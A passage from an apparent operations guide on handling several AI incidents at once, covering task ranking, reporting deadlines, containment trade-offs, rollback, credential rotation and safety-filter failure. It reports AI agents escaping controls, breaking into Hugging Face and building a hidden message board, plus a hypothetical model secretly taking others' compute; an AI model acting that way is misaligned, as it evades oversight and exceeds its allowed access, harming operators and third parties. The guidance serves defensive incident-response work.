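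Much of this transfers easily, including an area commander, separate records, common terms and liaison officers. A developer and its larger customers could name liaison officers in their contracts. Information hoarding may be a bigger problem for an AI company, because security teams restrict details of an intrusion and privacy rules limit access to conversations. So at least the area commander needs permission to see every incident record.

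Mutual aid, in which neighboring fire departments lend each other crews and equipment, works poorly between AI companies because a rival's engineer does not know the company's code and is not usually allowed to see its customers' data. The nearest substitutes are firms on retainer, suppliers' engineers and outside reviewers.

Unlike fire crews, engineers can work on two incidents from the same desk. The area commander can therefore reassign someone in minutes, but two incident commanders can also use the same engineer without knowing it. A simple precaution is to assign each specialist to one incident at a time and show the assignments on a shared board.

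AI incidents also move too fast for plans that cover 12 hours. For example, UK AISI stopped its agents within an hour of the alert in July 2026. So an area commander might need to review priorities every 30 minutes at first. Incident commanders need standing permission to contain a fast incident on their own systems without waiting for a review.

### A rule for ranking open incidents

NIST's factors for setting priorities describe how bad each incident is. An area commander with one engineer to assign also needs to know how much difference that engineer would make. Four questions help:

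- **Severity:** how much harm is the incident doing each hour?
- **Speed of spread:** how quickly is that harm growing?
- **Reversibility:** can anyone undo it later?
- **Cost of delay:** how much more harm will there be if the specialist starts later?

Under this rule, the specialist begins with any task where waiting until the next review could allow serious, irreversible harm. The area commander then ranks the remaining tasks by the harm each hour's delay would cause, divided by the number of hours the task will take. Ranking tasks is better than ranking whole incidents because a very serious incident may have nothing for this specialist to do yet.

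The division comes from a result in scheduling theory known as Smith's rule. Suppose that tasks A and B take t_A and t_B hours, and that each hour of waiting costs c_A and c_B. If A goes first, B waits for t_A hours at a cost of c_B × t_A. If B goes first, the cost is c_A × t_B. Starting with A is therefore cheaper when

c_A ÷ t_A > c_B ÷ t_B

This assumes the cost per hour stays the same. For an incident that is spreading, the commander should estimate the total harm over the wait. For example, one incident costs $100 in its first hour and doubles every hour, while another costs a steady $900 an hour. Over five hours the growing incident costs less, $3,100 against $4,500. Over six hours it costs more, $6,300 against $5,400.

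Many harms can't be measured in money, but a scale of low, medium and high will often be enough to rank tasks. When an attacker is involved, how fast the harm has grown so far is a poor guide, so the commander should assume it could grow quickly. The commander should also put legal deadlines in the calendar and set aside time to meet them, because missing one by an hour may matter more than any earlier delay.

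Nobody has tested this rule on AI incidents. Its inputs are guesses made within minutes, so small differences in the results mean little. When two tasks look equally urgent, the shorter one should go first because it frees the specialist sooner.

### Three incidents and one engineer

Suppose the travel company has three open incidents at 09:00. Staff reported them in this order: the agent is issuing wrong refunds again, the model behind the holiday sales assistant has stopped responding, and a thief is using a stolen access key to read customers' passport details. The company has two trained commanders, one security investigator, one lawyer and one engineer who understands its models.

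The head of operations becomes area commander. One commander handles the theft, and the other handles the refunds and the outage. All three incidents need the engineer.

| Engineer's task | Hours needed | Cost of each hour's delay | Cost ÷ hours | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the stolen key | 0.5 | More passport details taken, which nobody can recall | Irreversible | 1 |
| Move the sales assistant to a backup model | 1 | $900 in lost bookings | 900 | 2 |
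| Help trace what the thief read | 3 | None before 10:30, then a later warning to customers | Irreversible | 3 |
| Find the fault in the refund agent | 6 | $300 for handling refunds by hand, in office hours only | 50 | 4 |

The tracing can wait until 10:30 because the investigator will spend the first 90 minutes copying logs.

The table omits one urgent task, switching off the refund function. This takes 15 minutes, and the wrong refunds cost $4,000 an hour until somebody does it. A duty manager can do it without the engineer. If only the engineer had access, replacing the key first would add $1,850 to the cost of the refund incident, and switching off refunds first would give the thief another 15 minutes. The company can avoid that choice by training more people to use the switch.

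The engineer replaces the key by 09:30, restores the assistant by 10:30 and finishes the tracing by 13:30. The search for the refund fault then takes the rest of the day and part of the next morning. The total cost, excluding the theft, is $5,425. If the engineer had worked in the order staff reported the problems, the cost would have been $9,325 and the thief would have had the key until 16:45.

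At 17:00 the engineer still needs two and a half hours to find the fault, but the area commander sends the engineer home. Nobody handles refunds overnight, so the delay costs only $750 the next morning, and the company has a rested engineer to call if the thief returns.

The National Academies report provides some support for this caution. In it, people from Gulf Coast community organisations described being burned out and overwhelmed after long hours. The committee warned that relying too heavily on them could leave too few people for recovery from later disasters. Relief work is different from debugging, so the report doesn't show how many hours an engineer can safely work.

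Commanders also get tired. By 13:30 the sales assistant is working and the refund incident needs only the engineer, so the duty manager can take over both incidents. The second commander goes home and returns at 20:00 to run the theft response overnight.

At each handover, the outgoing commander should write down:

- what the team knows and what it only suspects
- every temporary change, such as the disabled refund function and the backup model
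- what the company has promised to customers or authorities, and by when
- the next decision and who will make it.

The two commanders should then talk it through. If possible, the area commander should avoid replacing the leaders of two incidents at the same time, since nobody would then fully understand either incident.

The company also needs a reserve in case another incident starts. A small company can't keep an engineer idle, but someone on a low-ranked task can serve as the reserve and drop that task if needed. From 13:30 to 17:00, the engineer looking for the refund fault is also the reserve. There is no reserve before 13:30, so the area commander should warn an outside firm at 09:00 that the company may need help.

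### Which reporting rules apply

The lawyer deals with the theft first. If the passport details belong to people in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation generally gives the company 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify a regulator. AI-specific laws cover fewer events, and neither the refund fault nor the outage would trigger any of the four sets of rules below. At a developer, however, one serious event can trigger several reporting deadlines.

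| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | When the clock starts | Time limit | Application date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Discovery of the incident | 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Frontier developers, to a new state office | A finding, or reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
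| Article 73, EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national authority or the EU's AI Office | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | Mostly from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it, to the AI Office and sometimes national authorities | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Underlying duty since 2 August 2025 |

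California and New York both regulate frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's law took effect at the start of 2026 (CalMatters, 2025), and CounselStack reproduces its reporting section. New York's equivalent is *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026).

These laws concern "critical safety incidents". The law firm Wiley lists New York's four types in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026): theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's definition is much the same. A theft of weights that has hurt nobody would not qualify under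 the first type.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In New York, according to Wiley, the developer must still send the 72-hour report. Failing to report can cost up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A commander therefore can't delay the deadline by refusing to declare an incident.

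Under the EU AI Act, a system's provider is the company that puts it on the market under its own name. A recruitment firm that sells a high-risk screening tool built on another company's model is therefore the tool's provider. Article 73 requires the firm to report an incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the tool and the harm. It normally has at most 15 days, but at most 10 for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

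artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an unofficial copy of the text, gives a start date of 2 August 2026. The regulation that amended the Act, published on EUR-Lex and in force since 27 July 2026, left that date unchanged but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements, which makes the start date confusing. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

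Article 73 therefore seems to apply to little before those dates. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal*, written before lawmakers adopted the change, also listed incident reporting among the postponed duties. Because the amendment does not expressly settle the point, a company with a high-risk product should get legal advice before relying on the delay. Systems already on the market come under the high-risk rules only if they later change substantially, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

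The amendment also changed who receives some reports. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), that duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later.

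The code allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Unlike the state laws, it covers theft of model weights even if nobody is hurt.

Its five-day reporting period starts when a developer knows or reasonably suspects that its own model was involved. If the Hugging Face breach had been reportable, OpenAI's period would probably have started around 20 July 2026, when it found the stolen credentials in its agents' files, rather than on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

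### One timeline and the number of reports

Suppose that in 2027 a developer's agent escapes its controls and breaks into the network of a hospital group with sites in New York and Ireland. Later that week, the developer discovers that an unrelated intruder has copied the weights of another model. The developer has signed the EU code, and the agent is not part of a high-risk system.

| When | What the developer learns | Clock that starts | Deadline |
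|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 09:00 | Its agent has caused a serious breach at the hospitals | EU code, cybersecurity breach | Day 5 |
| Day 1, 14:00 | The breach has injured a patient, and others are in imminent danger | Both states, imminent risk | Day 2, 14:00 |
| Day 1, 14:00 | As above | New York, critical safety incident | Day 4, 14:00 |
| Day 1, 14:00 | As above | California, critical safety incident | Day 16 |
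| Day 1, 14:00 | As above | EU code, serious harm to health | Day 16 |
| Day 3 | The patient has died | EU code, death | Day 13 at the latest |
| Day 4 | An intruder has copied another model's weights | EU code, cybersecurity breach | Day 9 |

If the disruption to the hospitals proved serious and irreversible, the EU code's limit would fall to two days. The developer should therefore ask the hospitals on Day 0 how serious the disruption is and whether it can be reversed.

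One report can meet several of the seven deadlines in the table. The breach, injury and death are one chain of events, so an EU report on Day 5 could cover all three. The code also allows a developer to include "multiple similar serious incidents" in the report on the first one, provided the report meets the first one's deadlines. The code does not define "similar", and an escaped agent and a human thief have little in common, so the cautious choice is to file a separate report on the weights by Day 9.

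The reporting sections of the California and New York laws have no rule on grouping incidents in one report. They refer to an incident involving "one or more" of a developer's models, so two models that fail in one event need only one report. Separate incidents should get separate reports that mention each other, unless the state office agrees to another arrangement. In either state, the weight theft would need to be reported as a critical safety incident only if it led to death or injury or met another part of the definition.

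Uncertainty about a link is no reason to delay a report. Both state laws allow amended reports, Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and the code tells developers to note what they do not yet know. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code excuses lateness in "exceptional circumstances", but a developer should not assume that a second incident would qualify.

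After the first report, the code requires an update at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Two unresolved incidents reported separately would need two series of updates. The Commission's template apparently has no clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, so the lawyer should write the report type at the top.

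From December 2027, a developer could also have to report under Article 73 if the model were part of its own high-risk system. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) treats this duty as separate from the one for general-purpose models. The overlap in the United States may eventually shrink, because both state offices can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, though New York would still require a copy of the federal report.

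The simplest way to manage the reporting is to keep one dated statement of facts for each incident and write every report from it. In the example, the developer could send its California report on Day 4, with the New York one, instead of drafting a new account 12 days later.

### Signs that coordination is failing

A supplier that gets the same question from two teams is often the first to notice a duplicate investigation. Within the company, two teams may request the same logs or find the same suspicious address. A second investigation is sometimes useful as an independent check, but the area commander should be the one who orders it.

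Customers and regulators can easily notice contradictory statements. The status page may list a problem as resolved while support staff are still apologising for it, or two reports may give different start times. A company can openly change its account, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its first explanation of its models' behaviour, but it should not have two current versions at once. If two versions are circulating, the area commander should hold new statements until one person has checked them against the statement of facts.

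An incident that nobody owns is harder to spot, because there may be no one to complain about it. The message board that OpenAI's agents built was one example. Incidents are most likely to lose their owner during a shift change, during a handoff from a security team to a model team, or when a more dramatic incident begins. At every review, the area commander should read out each open record with its owner, next action and deadline, and assign an owner to any record without one before the meeting ends.

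## When containing one failure worsens another

Once each incident has a commander and a place in the ranking, the teams responding to them can interfere with each other. A security team may cut off servers that an outage team needs, or an outage team may wipe a machine that holds evidence of a break-in. The area commander can catch these conflicts quickly only if the company has worked out beforehand how each containment measure affects the other incidents.

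### The measures a developer can take

Most planners start from the list of containment measures in *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which draws heavily on earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues. Its five categories are restrictions on users, on how often people can use a model, on its capabilities or features, and on its use cases, and shutdown. A developer can combine them, for example by slowing the service for most people while keeping normal access for an "allowlist" of essential customers. The measures work only while the developer controls access to the model, so the developer can't use them to recall a model whose weights are already public.

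O'Brien and colleagues were concerned with dangerous models and uses, so their list has no measure for an intruder in the developer's own systems. They mention rollback, a return to an earlier model, as a fallback for customers but don't give it a category. They leave out credential rotation, which is replacing keys and passwords and cancelling the old ones. CoSAI added rollback and credential rotation in 2025, along with resetting a model's memory and quarantining suspect data sources. For agents, *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* adds blocking outgoing network traffic and freezing queues of pending work.

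| Measure | Failure it suits best | How it can worsen another failure |
|---|---|---|
| Block accounts | Misuse | Warns an intruder who is working with those users |
| Limit request rates | Misuse or overload | Cuts service further for customers in an outage |
| Remove tools or capabilities | Model misbehaviour | Stops automated jobs that other responders need |
| Return to an earlier model | Model misbehaviour | Erases evidence or restores an old weakness |
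| Rotate credentials | Infrastructure compromise | Locks out servers and engineers during an outage |
| Shut down | Any severe failure | Creates an outage and can wipe evidence from memory |

The right-hand column is mostly reasoning, since few organisations have published accounts of such clashes.

A shutdown can be partial. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI had also put strict controls on its infrastructure while it patched the vulnerabilities, accepting that they would slow research, according to its *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*.

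### Saving evidence or stopping the harm

CoSAI's rule is to copy evidence before containment, but Microsoft's security team advises "containment before investigation", with the investigation running in parallel. A team that took CoSAI's advice too literally could spend an hour copying files while a thief kept stealing, but rushing to contain the theft could wipe the only record of how the thief got in.

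Responders can avoid much of this conflict if they know which evidence each step destroys. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how quickly it decays. The memory of the AI chips is lost first, followed by the full text the model received for a request, network traffic in transit, and the working memory of the host computers. Logs, document stores and agents' saved records last longer, and model weights and training data last longest.

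A team therefore rarely needs to delay containment to copy the weights. Waiting to capture the chips' memory also gains little, because current tools can seldom recover it unless engineers set up a way to record it beforehand. Disconnecting a server from the network stops most remote harm and leaves its disks and working memory intact, whereas cutting its power erases the memory. Some of CoSAI's containment steps also destroy evidence. For a model with memory, it suggests resetting the memory and purging conversation history, which could delete the instructions an attacker planted.

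A workable rule is to copy only what the next step would destroy, and to skip even that if copying would prolong serious, irreversible harm. This rule is a proposal that reconciles two pieces of published advice. OpenAI did something similar on 5 July 2026, when it took Artifactory offline but preserved its storage.

With several incidents open, one team may destroy another's evidence without knowing it exists. Outage engineers often repair a faulty server by wiping it and installing a clean copy. As soon as anyone suspects an intrusion, the area commander should freeze deletions and rebuilds on every system the intruder might have reached, and approve exceptions individually. This is also a proposal, and it will make some outages last longer.

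Responders may also disagree about whether to stop an intruder. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a presentation from the investment organisation In-Q-Tel, includes "surveillance vs. interdiction" among nine topics that a response policy should settle. O'Brien and colleagues note that it is sometimes worth letting attackers think nobody has noticed them, to learn who they are and how to keep them out. But if a misuse team blocks accounts that the intruder also uses, the intruder will know they have been noticed. If the two incidents might be linked, the teams should agree on a time to act together. Watching is hard to justify when the intruder can still take something the company can't recover, such as model weights.

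### Returning to an earlier model

Rollback is fast, keeps customers online, and is usually reversible, but it also replaces the system that investigators need to examine. The harmful output may have depended on a particular combination of model, instructions, retrieved documents and server settings, and nobody may be able to recreate that combination after the rollback.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun want developers to provide "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact system that produced it. They describe this as a missing capability. Until it is available, a company can keep the simpler records that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends, including the exact model and system version, the runtime settings and a log of changes. Responders should save these records before switching models.

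The older model may also be more dangerous. If the developer fixed a jailbreak last month, restoring a version from before the fix could help people who are misusing the model today. The older version may also have the same fault that prompted the rollback. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model secretly takes computing power from other users' sessions. The developer withdraws it and refuses to substitute any earlier model until tests show whether the earlier ones could do the same. An intruder who already had access when the developer saved the old version could have tampered with that version too.

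The developer can instead leave the current model running without its tools, which is better when the model can do little harm through text alone. Or it can shut the model down, which may be the only safe choice when nobody can vouch for any version.

Gekker and colleagues list automated rollback to known-safe checkpoints among the tools that companies could develop, so a planner shouldn't assume that one is ready to buy. A company can still keep a known-good version by hand. Before relying on it, staff should confirm that:

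- engineers saved it before the earliest sign of the intrusion
- its weights match a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, that the company signed at release and stored offline
- it passes today's safety tests, including tests for recently discovered jailbreaks
- it has run successfully on the current servers within the past month.

The hash check follows published forensic advice, but the other conditions are proposals. The safety tests are the easiest to neglect because nobody has a commercial reason to retest a model that customers no longer use.

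### Replacing credentials during an outage

Suppose an attacker has stolen some of a developer's access keys while half its servers are down. If the security team cancels every key at once, it locks out the attacker but may also lock out the servers. Those that are down can't receive the new keys, so they fail to log in when they restart. The tools engineers are using to repair them may also stop working.

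Waiting until the outage is over to cut off the thief's access protects the repair, but lets the thief keep using the stolen key in the meantime. Waiting is a bad choice if the key gives access to customer data or model weights, and a better one if it gives access only to an isolated test system.

CoSAI's guidance includes revoking leaked keys in the response to an incident but puts the wider rotation of keys and tokens under eradication and recovery. A company could follow that division by first canceling the keys it knows or strongly suspects the thief has, even if some servers fail. For the rest, it could then issue new keys alongside the old ones, move services across in groups, and cancel each old key once its group is working. This staged method is a proposal, and it would be wrong if the thief had reached the system that issues keys, because the new keys would be no safer.

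Staff should find out in advance which services would fail if a given key stopped working. They also need a few emergency credentials that don't depend on the company's normal login system, and an alert that goes off whenever anyone uses one.

### Bringing a service back too soon

Engineers trying to end an outage may see a rate limit or a blocked feature as one more obstacle, when another team may have put it there an hour earlier to contain misuse. Removing it clears the queue of waiting customers but also lets the misuse resume.

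Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that responders should remove a threat before they relax containment, because otherwise they restore the conditions they started with. The paper covers catastrophes in which AI systems escape human control, and it offers a framework rather than tested practice. OpenAI's experience supports this on a smaller scale, since its agents had a new message board by the day after OpenAI restarted the evaluations.

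Restoring service early can be justified, especially for customers who would suffer serious harm without it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest restoring access for an allowlist of safety-critical customers while limits remain for everyone else. They also warn that contracts promising a minimum level of service can pressure a developer to redeploy a dangerous model, and recommend that such contracts waive the minimum in exceptional circumstances. A lawyer needs to write those waivers before the incident, when the customer still has an incentive to agree.

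Every temporary limit should be labeled with its incident number and the name of that incident's commander. Only that commander should remove it, except through the override procedure. This is a proposal, but it takes little effort, and a single limit removed by mistake could do enough harm to justify it. Microsoft recommends continued monitoring after each limit is removed, because one successful test is weak evidence of how a model will behave when its answers vary.

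### When a safety filter loses its own server

Many developers screen requests and answers with a separate AI model that acts as a safety filter. The filter needs its own servers, so it can fail while the main model is still working. The system must then either let requests through unchecked (failing open) or refuse them all (failing closed).

When a content filter fails, some services let requests through unfiltered and others block them. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request to its Azure OpenAI service still completes without filtering if the filter is down or too slow. The reply carries the normal success code, so a deployer can discover the problem only by checking for an error message in the reply. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, its Guardrails product blocks the request if the filter model does not respond and the customer has set at least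 one category of harmful content to be blocked.

TrueFoundry, which sells software that routes requests to models, lets the operator choose how strictly to enforce a filter. It suggests that new users first record what the filter would have caught, then enforce its decisions but let requests through when it fails, and move to strict enforcement when they need strict compliance. The middle setting keeps a failed filter from taking down the customer's application, but it also means that an overloaded filter offers the least protection when traffic is heaviest.

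The choice can be put as a comparison of expected losses. Let p be the share of requests that the filter would rightly stop, H the harm from answering one of them, and B the loss from refusing a harmless request. Failing closed is better when

pH > (1 − p)B

When one request in 100,000 is harmful, failing closed (refusing every request while the filter is down) is worthwhile only if answering a harmful request does at least about 100,000 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. During a misuse campaign, the harmful share might rise to one in 1,000, which would lower the threshold to about 1,000 times. A filter that sensibly fails open on an ordinary day may therefore need to fail closed during a campaign.

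The interaction matrix above lists a provider outage and misuse as a coincidence. For a system whose filter fails open, a planner should change that entry to "worsens", because the outage removes a barrier to misuse.

A developer can make the choice less severe by assigning the remaining filter capacity to essential customers, or by turning off only the riskier features. It can also save unchecked conversations and examine them later, if its privacy rules allow. Anthropic already uses some classifiers to block in real time and more powerful ones to look for jailbreaks offline. The later check can identify the accounts responsible, but those users will already have received their answers.

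One proposed rule is that filters should fail closed for any capability that could cause severe harm, and for every capability during a misuse campaign. The abuse team should be able to change the setting without asking the outage team, but must tell that team, because a sudden wave of refusals looks much like a new outage.

### Strange outputs with an unknown cause

When a model starts giving strange answers, the cause may be tampering or its training. If someone tampered with it, responders need to isolate the servers first, so that they can save evidence and stop the intruder from altering the replacement too. If training is the cause, the quickest remedy is often to withdraw the feature or return to an earlier model, and isolating the servers only adds an outage.

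The causes look alike from outside. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data, hidden triggers, hostile instructions in a prompt and corrupted documents, and add that a working model may also produce a harmful result without any attack. In their invented example, a financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm using it can show that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, but only the developer, with access to the training data, can trace the fault to poisoned examples. A deployer in this position should call the developer before choosing between the two responses.

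Brennen reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents made public between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional, meaning they involved no attacker. This favours an innocent explanation for a new failure. But those incidents predate today's agents, and the press may never hear about attacks that companies keep quiet. The figure is also a poor guide when a company already has signs of an intruder.

Responders should first check the running weights against the signed hash. If they don't match, responders should assume a compromise until they find a harmless reason. A match makes tampering with the weights after release unlikely, but the cause could still be poisoned training data, hostile documents or ordinary server faults, like those that made Claude write Thai in 2025. Responders can then use the dated list of changes from triage to narrow the search.

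Brennen says that finding the full cause can take weeks, and recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. A sensible plan would start with steps that help under either explanation: removing the tools that let the model act through other software, saving the records, and leaving the machines running but isolated from sensitive systems. If the model is harmless without its tools, customers can keep using it for plain conversation while the checks continue.

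It is easier to contain part of a system if engineers have already restricted what the system can do. *SoK*, the study of critical infrastructure, recommends "bounded deployment", with narrow permissions, isolation boundaries, a way to roll back and human approval for important actions. A responder can then disable one permission without shutting down the whole service.

### When responders need the system they are repairing

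Responders increasingly use AI. Microsoft uses it to detect unusual outputs, examine more of them than people could read, and summarise incident discussions. If the model responders use is down, they lose this help when they have the most to read. If someone has tampered with it, its summaries may leave out important information.

CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI forensic tools too, and suggests running them in isolated environments. An investigator should therefore not ask a suspect model to analyse its own incident. One alternative is to switch to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did. A company can prepare this model in advance, test it on old logs and store it away from the production network. Even if it is weaker than the suspect model, it may be more useful because responders can trust it.

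Communication within the response team poses the same problem. The company's usual chat service is fast and familiar, and it keeps a record. But an intruder with a stolen employee login could see there which accounts the team plans to block. Moving to another service takes time and may leave out someone important.

Under the proposed rule, commanders and investigators move to a separate channel as soon as they suspect that an intruder can read staff accounts. The channel should use different passwords and a different supplier, and someone should print the phone numbers. Routine messages about the outage can stay on the normal service, partly because sudden silence there might warn the intruder. The playbooks and the emergency contact list also need copies outside the network, so that responders can still read them if logins fail.

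### Who may override a rule

Rules made in advance will sometimes be wrong, so someone must have the authority to override them. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to state explicitly who has this authority, which decisions software may make alone, and who decides if senior managers are unavailable. In their scenario about the model that takes other users' computing power, an automatic limit shuts off most access when more than 3% of answers draw complaints. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so at about 5 a.m. the duty team's leader consults the playbook and orders a full shutdown.

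Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to halt it. An AI company could similarly make it easier to stop something than to restart it. Anyone on duty could order a reversible stop, such as disabling a tool or disconnecting a server. Restarting it, or doing anything irreversible, such as deleting data, would require approval from the commander named for that system, or from the area commander if two incidents share it. Each override should have a written reason and expire after perhaps two hours unless the person who ordered it renews it.

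One weakness of this proposal is that an easy stop lets a nervous employee cause an unnecessary outage, and repeated false alarms will make people hesitate. Reversible stops are preferable because they limit that damage. Automatic stops also need care. Gruetzemacher favours circuit breakers (automatic stops designed for a quick reset) when systems cause harm accidentally, but more deliberate, escalating measures when an AI actively resists control.

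Under Microsoft's procedure, responders try to reduce active harm within the first hour, broaden their measures over the next 24 hours, and leave the permanent fix until later. The area commander could extend this to several open incidents by completing the first-hour measures for all of them before starting the longer work on any.

### Three failures in one afternoon

Suppose a developer normally answers 100,000 requests an hour. At 13:00 a cooling fault disables some of its servers. The remaining servers can answer 60,000 an hour, but the safety filter can check only 50,000 and lets the rest through unchecked. At 13:10 the abuse team finds 400 accounts using the model for fraud. At 13:20 an alert indicates that an intruder may have taken over an engineer's login and reached the server the developer uses to release its models.

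The outage team wants to switch to an earlier model that is small enough to serve everyone from the machines that still work. To do this, the team would have to wipe and rebuild several servers, including the one in the alert. The earlier model also lacks a recent protection against fraud. Spare servers for both the current model and the filter will be ready at 15:30.

The table compares two orders of action. It labels a step "practice" if organisations have publicly described taking it, "guidance" if published advice supports it, and "proposal" if it is based on the reasoning above.

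| Time | Service first | Containment first |
|---|---|---|
| 13:25 | Engineers start the rollback | Area commander freezes rebuilds and moves the commanders to a separate channel (proposal); security staff disconnect the release server but leave it on, and suspend the login (practice) |
| 13:30 | Rollback continues | Abuse team blocks the 400 accounts (practice); filter starts to fail closed (proposal) |
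| 13:40 | Rollback continues | Investigators copy the server's memory, then its logs (guidance) |
| 14:00 | Earlier model answers every request, half of them unchecked | Essential customers get first use of the filter (proposal) |
| 14:15 | No change | Running weights match the signed hash (guidance) |
| 15:00 | Security staff cancel every credential at once, and the service stops | Half of all requests still fail |
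| 15:30 | Abuse team blocks the accounts during the outage | Full service returns on the spare servers, but the accounts stay blocked (guidance) |
| 16:00 | Engineers restore logins by hand | Staff begin replacing other credentials in groups (proposal) |
| 17:00 | Service returns | Replacement continues without interruption |

At 15:00 the service-first order looks better, because it has left 40,000 requests unanswered and the other order has left 95,000. The other order looks better once the servers lose their credentials.

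| Result by 17:00 | Service first | Containment first |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that failed or that the filter refused | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Answers that no filter checked | 60,000 | 5,000 |
| Time the intruder kept access after the alert | 100 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time the fraud continued after discovery | 110 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Evidence on the release server | Mostly gone | Saved |

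The loss of evidence may have the longest-lasting effects. If responders restore service first, investigators can't establish whether the intruder copied the weights, so the developer may have to treat them as stolen.

Setting the filter to fail closed loses only 20,000 of the 120,000 requests and removes the main reason for the rollback. Once every request needs a check, the filter's limit of 50,000 an hour caps how many customers get an answer, and a smaller model would not raise that limit. The area commander should therefore decide how to set the filter before considering the outage team's request.

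These totals depend heavily on the invented two-hour credential failure. If it had lasted less than 48 minutes, fewer requests would have failed under the service-first order. If the alert had been a false alarm, caused by an engineer working unusual hours, the developer could have skipped the credential change. Only 40,000 requests would then have failed under the service-first order, but 85,000 answers would have gone out unchecked during a fraud campaign. A developer can rerun the comparison with its own figures, and the most useful one to measure first is how long its services take to recover when their keys change.

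## Keeping a deployer running when its provider fails

A deployer has almost none of the controls a developer has during an incident, such as choosing between servers, filters and versions of the model. It can't repair the model or restart the provider's machines, so it has to decide how to work without them.

A deployer also learns little about the cause of an outage. When ChatGPT's website failed on 18 November 2025, OpenAI (2025) posted the same sentence on its status page twice, nearly 40 minutes apart, blaming an unnamed third-party provider. Official notices can come too late to be useful. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, which tracks users' complaints, lists a 24-minute outage on 20 August 2026. The official acknowledgement came 39 minutes after the complaints began, when the outage was over.

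A deployer should send its own test request to each model every minute or so, and check both that an answer arrives and that it is correct. If the test fails from the office network but works from elsewhere, the fault is probably on the deployer's side.

A deployer has to do most of its preparation before a provider fails. It maps its dependencies, ranks its services, chooses a fallback for each, tests the fallbacks, and agrees with suppliers on how they will give notice. CoSAI recommends several of these steps, including an inventory that records how critical each model is. The order is a proposal, but each step uses the results of the one before.

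### Mapping what each service depends on

The map starts with a service that customers or staff use and traces everything that service needs. *SoK* includes data sources, model weights, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels in the AI supply chain, and warns that a compromise in that chain can create a shared risk for otherwise independent organisations. To plan for outages, a deployer should add its login system, the tools its agents use and the company that carries its web traffic.

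Two model providers may share some of these suppliers, so a deployer that pays for both can still lose both. Cloudflare is one such supplier, and it powers about 20% of the world's websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). On 18 November 2025, a change to a database doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare sends to all its machines, and the software that read the file failed. Most customers then could not log in to change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare tool that had also failed (Prince, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, 2025). Anyone who plans to leave a supplier in an emergency needs a way to do it without that supplier's login page.

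OpenAI later reported that its websites had failed but its API and mobile apps had kept working. IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025), a copy of Anthropic's status updates, lists only the claude.ai website as affected. An office whose staff used both websites would have lost both models, while a product that called OpenAI's models through the API could have kept running. The map should therefore record how the deployer reaches each model, as well as who provides it.

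A deployer's cloud supplier can also fail. In October 2025, a fault in the system that manages internet addresses for an AWS database disrupted many AWS services in northern Virginia. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, servers that customers were already running stayed healthy, but attempts to start new ones often failed for about 14 hours. For nearly three hours, customers could not open or update support cases. The summary doesn't mention any AI products, but a deployer whose software ran there could have lost its service whichever model it used.

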